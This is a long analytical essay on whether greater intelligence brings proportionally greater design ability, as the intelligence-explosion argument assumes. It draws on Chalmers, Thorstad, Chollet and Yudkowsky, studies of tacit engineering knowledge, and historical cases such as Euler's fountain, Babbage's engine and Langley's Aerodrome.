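Turing's colleagues were not a random sample either. In a group of only clever people, intelligence varies less and so accounts for less of the variation in anything else. If the correlation between intelligence and design capacity is 0.4 in the whole population, it falls to about 0.15 among people with IQs above 130, and a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.31. Among the mathematicians and scientists Thorstad's remark brings to mind, differences in design capacity would seem to have little to do with intelligence, even if intelligence had helped all of them get that far.

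These figures depend on the bell curves, which may fit badly at the extremes. A correlation also doesn't settle the question of proportionality, because it measures how closely two rankings go together, in units of standard deviations, rather than how much better the products are. With a correlation of 0.4, the top designers' machines could be twice as good as the average designer's or a thousand times as good.

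Whether a tendency is enough for an explosion depends on what happens when a generation fails. Suppose each more intelligent machine has a 90 percent chance of also being a sufficiently better designer. The chance that 50 generations all succeed is then about half a percent. But if each machine can make three independent attempts at a successor and can recognise a success, the chance rises to about 95 percent. A strong tendency can therefore be enough, even if smarter machines are not always better designers, as long as the designers test their creations for skill at design and do not choose them by general intelligence alone.

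### Capacity, training and interest

Chalmers could reply that a cleverer colleague who preferred number theory might have had the capacity to design a computer but never tried, and so would not be a counterexample.

Training is less straightforward. A mathematician who knew nothing about electronics could not have designed a computer in a week, but might have managed it after five years of study. If reasonable circumstances include those five years, the third premise becomes a claim about what the colleague could have learned, which is very hard to establish. The thesis also becomes hard to test, since its defenders can blame almost any failure on a lack of training.

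The reply also weakens Chalmers's own example, which is meant to show a small difference in capacity leading to a large difference in results. The average person lacked Turing's training too, and might have designed more with it. If training counts as part of a person's circumstances, we can't infer much about average people's capacity from the fact that they designed no computers. If it counts as part of their capacity, then Turing's was far greater than the average person's.

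A fair test would give people of different intelligence the same training, time and equipment, and compare their designs. Someone who blames the colleague's training should expect the more intelligent people to produce better designs. If they often did not, Thorstad would have his counterexample without speculating about Turing's contemporaries.

For machines, the gap between potential and trained skill would mostly cause delay. A system that could become an excellent designer is no use as one until someone trains it. Chalmers allows decades for each of the later stages of his argument, which leaves time for this training, but a faster intelligence explosion would not.

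### Restricting the thesis to some systems

Chalmers can also reply that people are the wrong test. His thesis needs to hold only for one class of systems, such as AI systems with a particular architecture, and neither Turing nor the colleague belongs to that class. The formal version concerns systems "downstream" of us, which also excludes Turing's colleagues. On this reply, the first premise of the thought experiment is false.

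This is a good defence, but it would require Chalmers to give up his evidence. If facts about people do not count against the restricted thesis, the difference between Turing and an average person does not count in its favour. He could try to keep the example as a rough analogy, but the cleverer colleague would then be an equally relevant analogy on the other side.

Chalmers also restricts the thesis by adding in brackets that it may cover only "increases of a certain sort", words that Thorstad's quotation leaves out. Chalmers could therefore say that the colleague's extra intelligence was of the wrong sort, perhaps a gift for languages or pure mathematics. But he would need to describe the right sort without referring to design ability. If the right sort is whatever kind of intelligence makes an agent a better designer, the thesis is true, but we can't use it to predict which systems will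 be better designers.

### Replacing intelligence with design skill

The most direct way to avoid the objection is to replace intelligence with another ability, and Chalmers suggests programming ability. He finds it not unreasonable to think that people can create systems with more programming ability than their own, and that those systems can do the same in turn. Turing's colleague may then be cleverer than Turing but has less of the relevant ability.

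Thorstad accepts that the new version would serve Chalmers's purpose, but denies that the Turing example supports it. The example would have to show that a small difference in design capacity between two people led to a large difference in the design capacity of the systems they designed. But it is not obvious that Turing's systems had any design capacity, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. One could reasonably take his achievements as evidence that he was much better.

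Both points are right. If the measure is skill at designing machines, Turing's computer scores about zero, however useful it was for other things, and so does the average person's lack of a computer. And if people judge designers' capacity by what they produce, a large difference in products implies a large difference in capacity. Chalmers would need a separate measure of design capacity to call Turing's advantage small, and he does not give one. The replacement answers the objection about the cleverer colleague but leaves the argument with no historical support, so the evidence has to come from machines that can do some design.

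The replacement also means that the explosion would be in skill at programming or AI design, and any link between that skill and other abilities would need separate support. Chalmers acknowledges this under the name "correlation obstacles". A rapid rise in programming ability might not bring a greater ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace. Depending on how one measures intelligence, it might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. He calls the extent of these correlations an open question but suspects there will be enough to make an explosion interesting.

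*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, makes a similar distinction. It argues that the only abilities necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion are those used to improve intelligence itself. Bostrom's list of "superpowers" includes this ability, along with strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine could in principle be excellent at improving intelligence and poor at persuading people. Whether an explosion happened would then depend on how hard it is to improve intelligence, while how much it mattered would depend on how that ability is linked to the others.

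In a comment under the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, one reader proposes research output as a different replacement. If investment in AI research makes each unit of AI research work cheaper fast enough, the total amount of effective research could accelerate, and intelligence would rise as a result, however one measures it. This version does not require ranking designers by intelligence, and it allows each further gain to be harder than the last. The reader concedes that it does not establish that machines will become orders of magnitude smarter than people. But AI might do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, which the reader thinks would matter just as much in practice. The example of the cleverer colleague does not count against this argument, though its supporters must still show that AI systems can do the research.

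### Teachers, betterness and learning to learn

The difference between being good at something and being good at producing more of it matters in several other arguments. One concerns a superteacher, who outdoes every existing teacher and so supposedly trains even better ones. This case is ambiguous in the same way as that of Turing's colleague, because the best teacher of children in a country may be mediocre at training teachers. The definition obscures this by counting teacher training among the things a superteacher excels at. Chalmers also doubts that anyone could produce the first superteacher, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training would obviously do it. AI is better placed in that respect, because machine learning looks extendible.

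In his June 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion", the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve themselves and the theory, and soon makes everything around them much better. Few people expect this to happen, because a better cup of tea and a better car have little in common. "Better" is a word for what we want, and there may be no powerful theory behind it. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is much the same, a summary of many mental abilities with no single theory behind them all.

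The comparison has some force if intelligence is an average of performance over many tasks. An average has no mechanism of its own, so a designer can raise it only by raising performance on particular tasks, which may not include AI design. But mental abilities could share mechanisms, whereas tea and cars do not. The general factor in human test scores is compatible with this, though psychologists disagree about its cause. Language models provide a clearer contrast, because developers improved them on many tests at once by adding data and computing power. No similar method improves tea, cars and everything else that people call better. Hanson's parody is therefore not a good reason to think that general gains are impossible, but it leaves open whether those gains extend to design.

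Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, distinguishes a system's ability to do a task from its ability to improve its own intelligence at that task. A system might use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities, but Walsh sees no reason why this should enable it to improve the learning algorithm. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and objects, mostly through more data and larger networks. This had not led the algorithms to improve themselves, and people had to work hard for every improvement.

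Walsh directs the complaint at Chalmers's remark that once people have produced an AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the algorithm. Chalmers does not confuse the two abilities there, because people do the improving. Walsh's doubt about how easy the improvement would be is relevant to the remark, but the distinction between the abilities applies to the later stage, where machines design their successors. The example of speech recognition is weak evidence about that stage. A speech recogniser cannot design anything, so we cannot judge from its failure to improve deep learning whether a system with wider abilities would improve it.

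Walsh also points out that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. IQ scores have risen over the past century, but slowly, by about three points per decade according to Chalmers. People are a fair example of intelligent agents with little power to make themselves more intelligent. This bears less directly on design, because the thesis covers anything an agent can create, including but not limited to a better version of itself. Someone who cannot rewire their own brain may still be able to build a more intelligent machine.

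The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in all domains, including AI research. This is Good's argument again, and it applies only to a system that already surpasses people at everything. An intelligence explosion is supposed to explain how such a system comes about. Before that point, a machine could be better than people in most domains but worse at AI research, and Yampolskiy's definition doesn't rule that out.

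Yampolskiy seems to accept that the reply is limited. He quotes his earlier observation that human programmers have access to their own source code, their DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He added in that work that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to understand itself well enough. He expects a superintelligent system to improve intelligence further if it can, but he regards the possibility that it can as speculation. He calls Walsh's distinction "probably the strongest" of the objections to an intelligence explosion that he considers.

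## What designing takes besides intelligence

Besides intelligence, designers need knowledge of their field, practical know-how, tools, the chance to experiment, and the work of other people. They also need research taste, which is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying. A cleverer colleague of Turing's could have lacked any of these. Extra intelligence might make one of them unnecessary, help a designer acquire it faster, or do neither. The more of them it can replace, the more believable the proportionality thesis becomes.

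### How design differs from analysis

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) distinguished analysis, in which scientists study how things are, from synthesis, in which engineers work out how things ought to be to achieve a goal. A designed object's materials and organisation (its inner environment) have to work in its surroundings (its outer environment). A clock for finding longitude at sea had to keep accurate time on a rolling ship, so it needed many delicate properties that are useless in a clock on land.

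A designer who knows exactly what is required must still find something that meets the requirement. Simon's example is "means for scratching diamonds". Many substances might do the job, but nobody has a design until they find at least one real material that is hard enough. Engineers also often have trouble predicting how components will behave together, even when they know the laws that govern each one.

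The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti argued in a 1990 book that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge", different from the science it interacts with. Schmidt (2008), in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, an article named after the book, applies the idea to structural engineering. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, set out Vincenti's six kinds of design knowledge:

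- fundamental design concepts, such as how a type of device works and its usual layout
- criteria and specifications
- theoretical tools, including mathematics and physics
- quantitative data
- practical considerations, such as how a factory will make the device
- "design instrumentalities", which include procedures, ways of thinking and judgement

Of the kinds of knowledge Vincenti describes, theoretical tools and ways of thinking are close to what people usually mean by intelligence, but the others mostly have to come from somewhere else. Vincenti drew his examples from mid-twentieth-century aircraft design, before engineers used computers much. Stacey and colleagues think he also left out methods, the explicit procedures that engineers teach one another. In one such method, a team considers the ways a product could fail and how likely and severe each failure would be. Methods can make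 up for some lack of ingenuity, though the results of many still depend on the user's skill.

Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge: transfer from science, invention, theoretical research, experimental research, design practice, production and direct trial. An intelligent person can learn existing results faster and derive some new ones from theory. But if nobody has measured how a new alloy behaves and theory does not predict it, someone has to test the alloy. AI systems can acquire published knowledge more easily than unpublished know-how, because developers can train a model on more text than any person could read.

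### Copying the TEA laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new laser. The TEA laser produces its beam in carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The solution was to use pulses too short for an arc to form and to send the discharge across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

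In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back or call again. He was told of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

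Collins later described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows a wire connecting the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Builders who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

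The length matters because a longer wire has more inductance, which slows changes in the current. In a simple circuit, the time a capacitor takes to discharge is about

$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. Four times the inductance doubles the time, which gives an arc longer to form. This is textbook physics, so a sufficiently clever builder could have found the fault by reasoning. But the builder would first have had to suspect the wire, on a bench full of other possible causes. When a different laser turned out to depend on the inductance of its transformer, a member of Origin said that only previous experience had enabled him to notice.

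The electrodes would have been harder to get right through intelligence alone. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this could not manage it, and could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The equations did not show how much error the laser would tolerate, and the experts did not understand the laser well enough to say. One of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

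Some physicists deliberately left information out of their articles to keep it from competitors, so not all of the missing knowledge was tacit, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot state. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Fuller articles might have helped more laboratories, but when a very detailed one did appear, an American group that planned to follow it still began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

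Collins's study shows that trained physicists with the published literature often failed. He did not compare their intelligence, so the study leaves open whether much more intelligent physicists would also have failed. People can also rebuild know-how through their own experiments. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. But rebuilding know-how can take far longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, partly because they lacked the know-how.

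AI research has its own know-how. Willison (2018) quotes Chollet's complaint that AI researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells" because they did not deeply understand their tools. Know-how is probably easier to transfer in software than in laser building, since engineers can copy a program exactly and record every step of an experiment. An AI system with access to a laboratory's code and records could learn much that is not in the laboratory's papers.

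### Taste and experiments

The people who built the first TEA laser kept working on it despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. A journal then rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. Everyone involved had relevant training, but they disagreed about what was worth trying. The builders may have had better taste or better luck, and one success is not enough to tell which.

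Taste is valuable because testing ideas is slow. Suppose each test takes a month and one idea in 20 works. A researcher who picks ideas at random needs 20 months on average to find one that works, while a researcher whose picks work one time in five needs five months. Intelligence can help researchers see that an idea is bound to fail before they test it. It can also help them learn more from each result, so that they develop good taste after fewer experiments. But they still need results to learn from, and someone new to a field has none. Researchers can test whether more capable AI models have better taste.

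Simon described how engineers designed early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, with only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of their designs had serious flaws, and most of their predictions about performance were startlingly inaccurate. They made progress by building systems, watching how the systems behaved and modifying them. Simon allowed that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but he knew of no expert with specific ideas about how.

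A more intelligent designer would need fewer simulations and prototypes. Simon points out that people can know all the right premises and still find it very hard to work out what follows from them, which is why computer simulations can be informative. But when the premises are unknown, such as the habits of a computer's users, reasoning can only suggest what to observe.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the work of others

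Some of what designers rely on may not be in any individual's head. In a review of a 2010 book by Collins, Taber reports Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to society and that individuals draw on it like parasites. Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", where he claimed that intelligence depends on its situation and that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, would create superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

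Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed by this use of the theorem, which he considers trivial. Yudkowsky's answer is that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods find more of them than others. A program that always gives a coin a 73 percent chance of landing heads is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, at

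$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

and so adapts to a coin with any bias. If the coin repeats the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, whereas a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. This is a good reply to the claim that no system is more general than another, but it does not show that more general systems are better designers.

Chollet also argued that a mind needs a suitable body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. A designed mind might need much less upbringing. He granted that every mind needs some experience, but pointed out that this could mean three days or three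 decades.

Chollet also makes an argument close to Thorstad's. If the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power and solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable, and he thinks they don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. The same reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would imply that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players in three days, which no person could have done by reinventing the game's strategy alone.

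AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the accumulated work of others. But Go is unusually well suited to this, because its rules are fully known, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has a clear result. Most engineering has none of these advantages. AlphaGo Zero, which people designed, also did not design anything itself.

Chollet wrote that future AIs would be unable to develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky answered that people need large groups to do this because human brains are limited and did not evolve to build AI, whereas a machine could be larger, faster and specialised in programming. He also cited chess champion Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of people choosing their moves together online as evidence that human groups combine their abilities inefficiently. The game is weaker evidence about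 engineering, because engineers can divide a design among specialists, while Kasparov's opponents had to agree on each move.

Chollet's point creates a difficulty for Chalmers's argument, which starts with AI₀, the creator of the first machine beyond human level. If AI₀ is a whole research community with its tools and records, a machine can be more intelligent than any individual and still be a worse designer than the community that built it. The chain of improvements then cannot start until machines, perhaps many copies working together, can design better than the community. They could use the same tools and records to do this, though.

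Chollet also claimed that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times faster if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. The speedup depends on how much of their time they spend waiting for experiments. If waiting takes up 2 percent of their time and cannot be shortened, progress is about 48 times faster, but if it takes up 25 percent, progress is only four times faster. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller, quicker experiments, which would help only if those experiments were informative enough.

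Finally, Chollet argued that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replied that this is a problem for humans, who start learning from scratch at birth, while people can copy what a machine has learned. That seems right, and it gives designers that are machines an advantage. But any software can be copied, so a machine of modest intelligence would have the same advantage.

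### Design without intelligence

Evolution produced human minds without any intelligence. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit many of the differences that helped. This took at least 3.5 billion years, while people have been writing AI programs for about 70. Even the last stage, after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6.5 million years ago, required a huge number of trials. At 25 years per generation, that is 260,000 generations. If each generation had 10,000 breeding adults, a number assumed only to give a sense of scale, the total is 2.6 billion lives.

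Selection also has trouble producing some designs. Yudkowsky notes that animals never evolved steel bones or wheels, because small, useful changes don't easily lead to them. He also considers an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If the genes are independent, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so selection hardly favours the combination. An engineer who understands what the ten parts do can include them all from the start.

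Chalmers finds his evolutionary argument for human-level AI plausible, though he mentions the reply that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. The worry about luck is reasonable, because we would see that evolution had succeeded in our case even if such successes were very rare. Chalmers also allows that a chain of self-improvement could in principle start from a system far less intelligent than a human, if that system could improve itself or design better ones. Evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones.

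Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also finds solutions that nobody specified. The training program measures the network's error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a single weight *w* and an error *E*, each step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dE}{dw}$$

where η controls the size of the step. If the error is (*w* − 3)², the weight starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the first three steps take it to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, and later steps bring it ever closer to 3. The program never has to understand the problem. It is also far more efficient than random mutation, because one calculation gives the best direction for every weight at once. Trying out a change to each weight separately would take a billion tests for a network with a billion weights.

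This process still takes intelligence, because people choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error. For AlphaGo Zero, they supplied the rules of Go and a learning procedure, and the system learned its strategy through training. The designers needed to know how to set up the search, but they did not need to be good at Go. This is another reason why a person's ability at a task can differ from their ability to build a system for it.

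### Intelligence as a way to save trials

Evolution produced intelligent animals without using intelligence, so intelligence is not necessary for producing an intelligent system. It is also not sufficient for good design, because designers need facts they cannot work out by thinking. Intelligence mainly helps by reducing the number of trials. Suppose a design involves ten yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. A designer who tries the combinations in random order needs about 512 trials on average. If the designer can use theory to settle seven of the choices, only eight combinations remain, and the average falls to 4.5.

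Reasoning that reduces the number of trials can make an otherwise impossible design possible. With 40 two-way choices there are about a trillion combinations, and finding the one that works at one trial per second would take about 17,000 years on average. A designer who could settle 30 of the choices by reasoning would finish in less than 20 minutes. Evolution and gradient descent avoid the full search by building on partial successes, so they work only where partial successes exist.

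A designer's results depend on both its intelligence and how many trials it can run. A less intelligent system that can run a million experiments might produce a better design than a more intelligent one that can run ten. For the same reason, more intelligence doesn't necessarily increase design capacity proportionately. If an AI developer needs ten month-long training runs to find a good model, better judgement might reduce the number to three, and perfect judgement to one, but that run would still take a month.

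## Brilliant people and failed machines: Leibniz, Euler, Babbage and Langley

Thorstad's objection needs real examples of brilliant people who were poor at design, but he names none. Some famous candidates are Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Leonhard Euler, Charles Babbage and Samuel Langley. All four were leading scholars of their time, and popular histories connect each with a machine that failed.

The cause of each failure matters more than the failure itself, because a good designer's machine can still fail. Builders can ignore good advice, and money can run out before anyone finishes a sound design. Even when the design was at fault, the designer may have lacked only knowledge of the field, which training could have supplied.

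### Leibniz's windmills

Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton and built one of the first machines that could multiply. In 1679 he proposed using windmills to help drain the silver mines of the Harz mountains in northern Germany. Water wheels drove the mines' pumps, but in dry spells the streams were too low to turn the wheels. In one version of the plan, windmills would lift the used water back up to ponds so it could turn the wheels again. Leibniz worked on the project for about six years and tried more than one kind of windmill, including one with an upright axle. None drained the mines reliably, and in 1685 the duke of Hanover stopped the work.

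Historians disagree about who was to blame. Wakefield (2010) writes in *Leibniz and the Wind Machines* that historians of mining have generally sided with the "professionals" in the Hanoverian mining administration. He asks whether the mining office thwarted Leibniz, and whether Leibniz was really an amateur and an outsider. Wakefield finds the beginning of an answer in the peculiar role of the mines' investors and shareholders.

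If Leibniz misjudged the wind or the pumps, then one of the most intelligent people of his century was a poor designer of mining machinery, even after six years of practice. But if officials or shareholders withheld support from a workable scheme, its failure is weak evidence about his ability. The windmills' poor performance is some evidence against him, but it isn't conclusive, because a designer who has to fight for every trial gets fewer chances to correct mistakes.

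### Euler and the king's fountain

Euler was the most productive mathematician of the eighteenth century. In January 1778 Frederick the Great of Prussia wrote to Voltaire about a fountain he had wanted at Sanssouci, his summer palace in Potsdam. Euler, who was blind in one eye and whom Frederick called "the Cyclops", had calculated the machinery for raising water to a basin, from which it would run down to the fountain. Exclaiming "Vanity of vanities! Vanity of geometry!", Frederick complained that his mill, built according to geometry, could not raise a drop to within fifty paces of the basin.

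The story suited a view of Euler that was already forming. Condorcet's eulogy of 1783 praised the mathematician and belittled the physicist. In 1937 the popular historian E. T. Bell wrote that if the universe failed to fit Euler's analysis, the universe was in error. A physicist explained in 1999 that the fountain had failed because Euler left out friction.

In *Euler's involvement in practical hydrodynamics on the eve of ideal flow theory*, Eckert checked the story against the documents and found that all the later versions rest on Frederick's letter, written nearly 30 years after the events. In 1789 the king's last architect published a detailed history of the royal building projects. It describes the fountain project over about ten pages and names many people who contributed to the bungling, but not Euler.

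The project began in 1748. Pumps were to push water from the river Havel through a pipe about a kilometre long to a reservoir about 50 metres higher. The first pipes were wooden and burst. The metal pipes that replaced them were too narrow to carry enough water. The Seven Years' War interrupted the work in 1756. It resumed in 1763, and Frederick gave up a few years later.

Euler was involved for about a month in the autumn of 1749. On 21 September he wrote that he feared the water would fall far short of the height Frederick wanted. Nine days later he recommended new experiments on the strength of lead pipes, because guessing their thickness was too risky. After the wooden pipes burst, he warned Frederick that the machine as it stood would never raise a drop to the reservoir, and that all its force would go into destroying itself and the pipes. Frederick thanked him but made no changes.

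Euler then worked out the theory in a paper for the Berlin academy. A pipe that is strong enough to hold still water may burst when a pump sets the water moving, because the pump also has to accelerate everything in the pipe. In modern terms, for a pipe of constant width and with friction ignored, the pressure at the bottom is that of a column of still water whose height is

$$h + \frac{a}{g}L$$

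where *h* is the height of the lift, *L* the length of the pipe, *a* the water's acceleration and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Euler's example was a pipe 3,000 feet long that delivers 6,701 cubic feet of water an hour to a height of 60 feet. He calculated a pressure equal to that of a column 330 feet high, five and a half times what someone who considered only the height would expect. On the simplified formula, this corresponds to an acceleration of about 9 percent of gravity.

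The remedy was to make the pipe as wide and as short as possible. If the pipe is twice as wide, the same flow needs only a quarter of the speed and a quarter of the acceleration, so the pressure in the example falls from 330 feet to about 128. Euler left out friction, which would have raised the pressure further. The omission made his warning too mild, if anything, so it cannot explain why the pipes burst.

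Nobody at Sanssouci tried Euler's remedy, so we don't know whether his fountain would have worked. But his diagnosis was right, and he asked for an experiment where theory could not supply the answer. Eckert notes that builders elsewhere, such as at the palace of Nymphenburg in Bavaria, followed the same rules without knowing why they worked. Either mathematics or craft experience could have saved the project, but the king's builders used neither. The king did not listen to Euler, so the fountain is a poor choice as the standard example of a genius who could not design.

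### Babbage's unbuilt engine

Babbage held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge. His difference engine was a machine for calculating and printing mathematical tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time. A machine that holds the numbers 16, 7 and 2 can add 2 to 7 to get 9, then add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. More complicated formulas need more levels of differences, and each level needs another column of number wheels.

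The British government began paying for the first engine in 1823. Work stopped ten years later, after Babbage fell out with Joseph Clement, the engineer who was making the parts. The government had spent about £17,000, and in 1842 it formally abandoned the project. Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage designed a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 2, which nobody built in his lifetime.

Histories of computing often said that Babbage's engines needed more precision than Victorian workshops could achieve. In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to test this by building Difference Engine No. 2. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the team, led by the curator Doron Swade, used modern manufacturing methods but never exceeded the precision that Babbage could have achieved. They also analysed materials from his time to find the closest match. The calculating section was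 finished in 1991 and completed its first major calculation without error that November. The printing section followed in 2002. The whole machine has 8,000 parts, weighs five tons and works as Babbage intended.

The museum concludes that Babbage's failure had as much to do with "politics, economics, and personalities" as with technology. That seems right about the design, which matters most here. Babbage designed a complex machine without building it to find its faults, and it worked when others built it more than 140 years later.

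The reconstruction is less conclusive evidence that Babbage could have got the machine built. His twenty drawings left out tolerances, materials and manufacturing methods, so the team had to make new drawings for every part. They also had modern machine tools. Tech Monitor reported that the calculating section took five years and cost £750,000, two-thirds of which came from computer companies. The team also built Difference Engine No. 2, whereas the government had spent its money on a different machine.

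Weissberger's account of a lecture by Swade, *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer*, reports that others whom Babbage inspired also tried to build his machines and failed. This suggests that the difficulty did not lie only in Babbage's character. But in 1853 the Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed a working difference engine, smaller and cruder than Babbage's. They were much less eminent than he was, and they settled for a design they could finish.

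Whether Babbage counts as a capable designer depends on how much of his failure was due to circumstances. If his quarrel with the chief engineer was bad luck, he had the capacity but lacked the opportunity. If he would have quarrelled with any engineer and kept improving the plans until the money ran out, his own behaviour was the obstacle. He ranks far above the Scheutzes if design capacity covers only drawings, but below them if it covers finished machines.

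### Langley and the Wright brothers

Langley was an astronomer known for his research on the Sun, and from 1887 he was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* compares the post to being unofficial chief scientist of the United States. On 6 May 1896 his Aerodrome No. 5, an unpiloted machine 13 feet long with a small steam engine, flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River. This was the first successful engine-powered flight by a heavier-than-air craft of substantial size. Another of his machines flew 4,200 feet that November.

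The War Department then gave Langley $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. His team spent much of the next five years on the engine. As Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* recounts, a New York engineer, Stephen Balzer, built a first version that produced only 6 to 8 horsepower. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it until it produced 52 horsepower and weighed only 120 pounds. On 7 October 1903 a catapult launched the Great Aerodrome from a houseboat with Manly aboard, and it fell straight into the river. It did the same on 8 December, and Manly nearly drowned. Nine days later Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk with a 12-horsepower engine.

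Langley had largely scaled up his models, but structures do not scale up that simply. If a builder makes every part of a model four times as long, wide and thick, using the same materials, the weight rises by a factor of 64, but the wing area and the cross-section of each spar rise only by a factor of 16. Each square inch of spar then bears four times as much load. Each square foot of wing must also support four times as much weight, so the machine has to fly twice as fast to stay up.

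Researchers disagree on some details of the crashes. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* attributes the October crash to part of the machine apparently catching on the catapult. But NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 thought the structure had very probably collapsed because it was not rigid enough. Wind-tunnel tests of model wings in 2004 also showed them twisting out of shape at launch.

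A stronger Aerodrome would still have been hard to fly. Its tail moved only up and down, and its rudder was in the middle of the fuselage, where it had little effect. Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, also points to the "Langley Law", according to which a machine needs less power the faster it flies. It sounds absurd, but Langley's data seemed to support it. A slow wing has to meet the air at a steep angle to hold the weight up, which causes a lot of drag, and flying faster allows a flatter angle. A simple formula for the drag *D* at speed *v* is

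$$D = Av^2 + \frac{B}{v^2}$$

where *A* and *B* depend on the machine. If both are 1, raising the speed from 0.5 to 1 cuts the drag from 4.25 to 2, just as Langley would have expected. Raising it from 1 to 2 brings the drag back up to 4.25 and more than quadruples the power required. Langley had measured part of the curve and taken it for the whole.

The Wrights started with full-sized gliders and learned to fly them. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of many wing shapes. They treated control as a separate problem. The pilot could twist the wings to roll the machine, and on the 1902 glider he could also turn a rudder to keep it from swinging off course.

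| | Langley's Great Aerodrome | The Wrights' 1903 Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 from the War Department, plus further grants | About $1,000 of the brothers' own |
| Schooling | Langley had no college degree; Manly had an engineering degree from Cornell | Neither brother went to college |
| Engine | 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Wing research | A large whirling arm and flying models | Up to 200 small wings in a wind tunnel |
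| Piloted flights or glides before 1903 | None | 700 to 1,000 glides in 1902 alone |

Langley had taught himself much of what he knew, so the usual contrast between a learned professor and two bicycle mechanics is misleading about schooling. The big differences were that Langley had about 50 times as much money as the Wright brothers and that they ran different kinds of trials. The Wrights flew gliders, and a glide is cheap and teaches a pilot who survives it something about both the machine and flying. Langley got two full-sized trials, two months apart, and each ended before anyone could learn how the machine handled.

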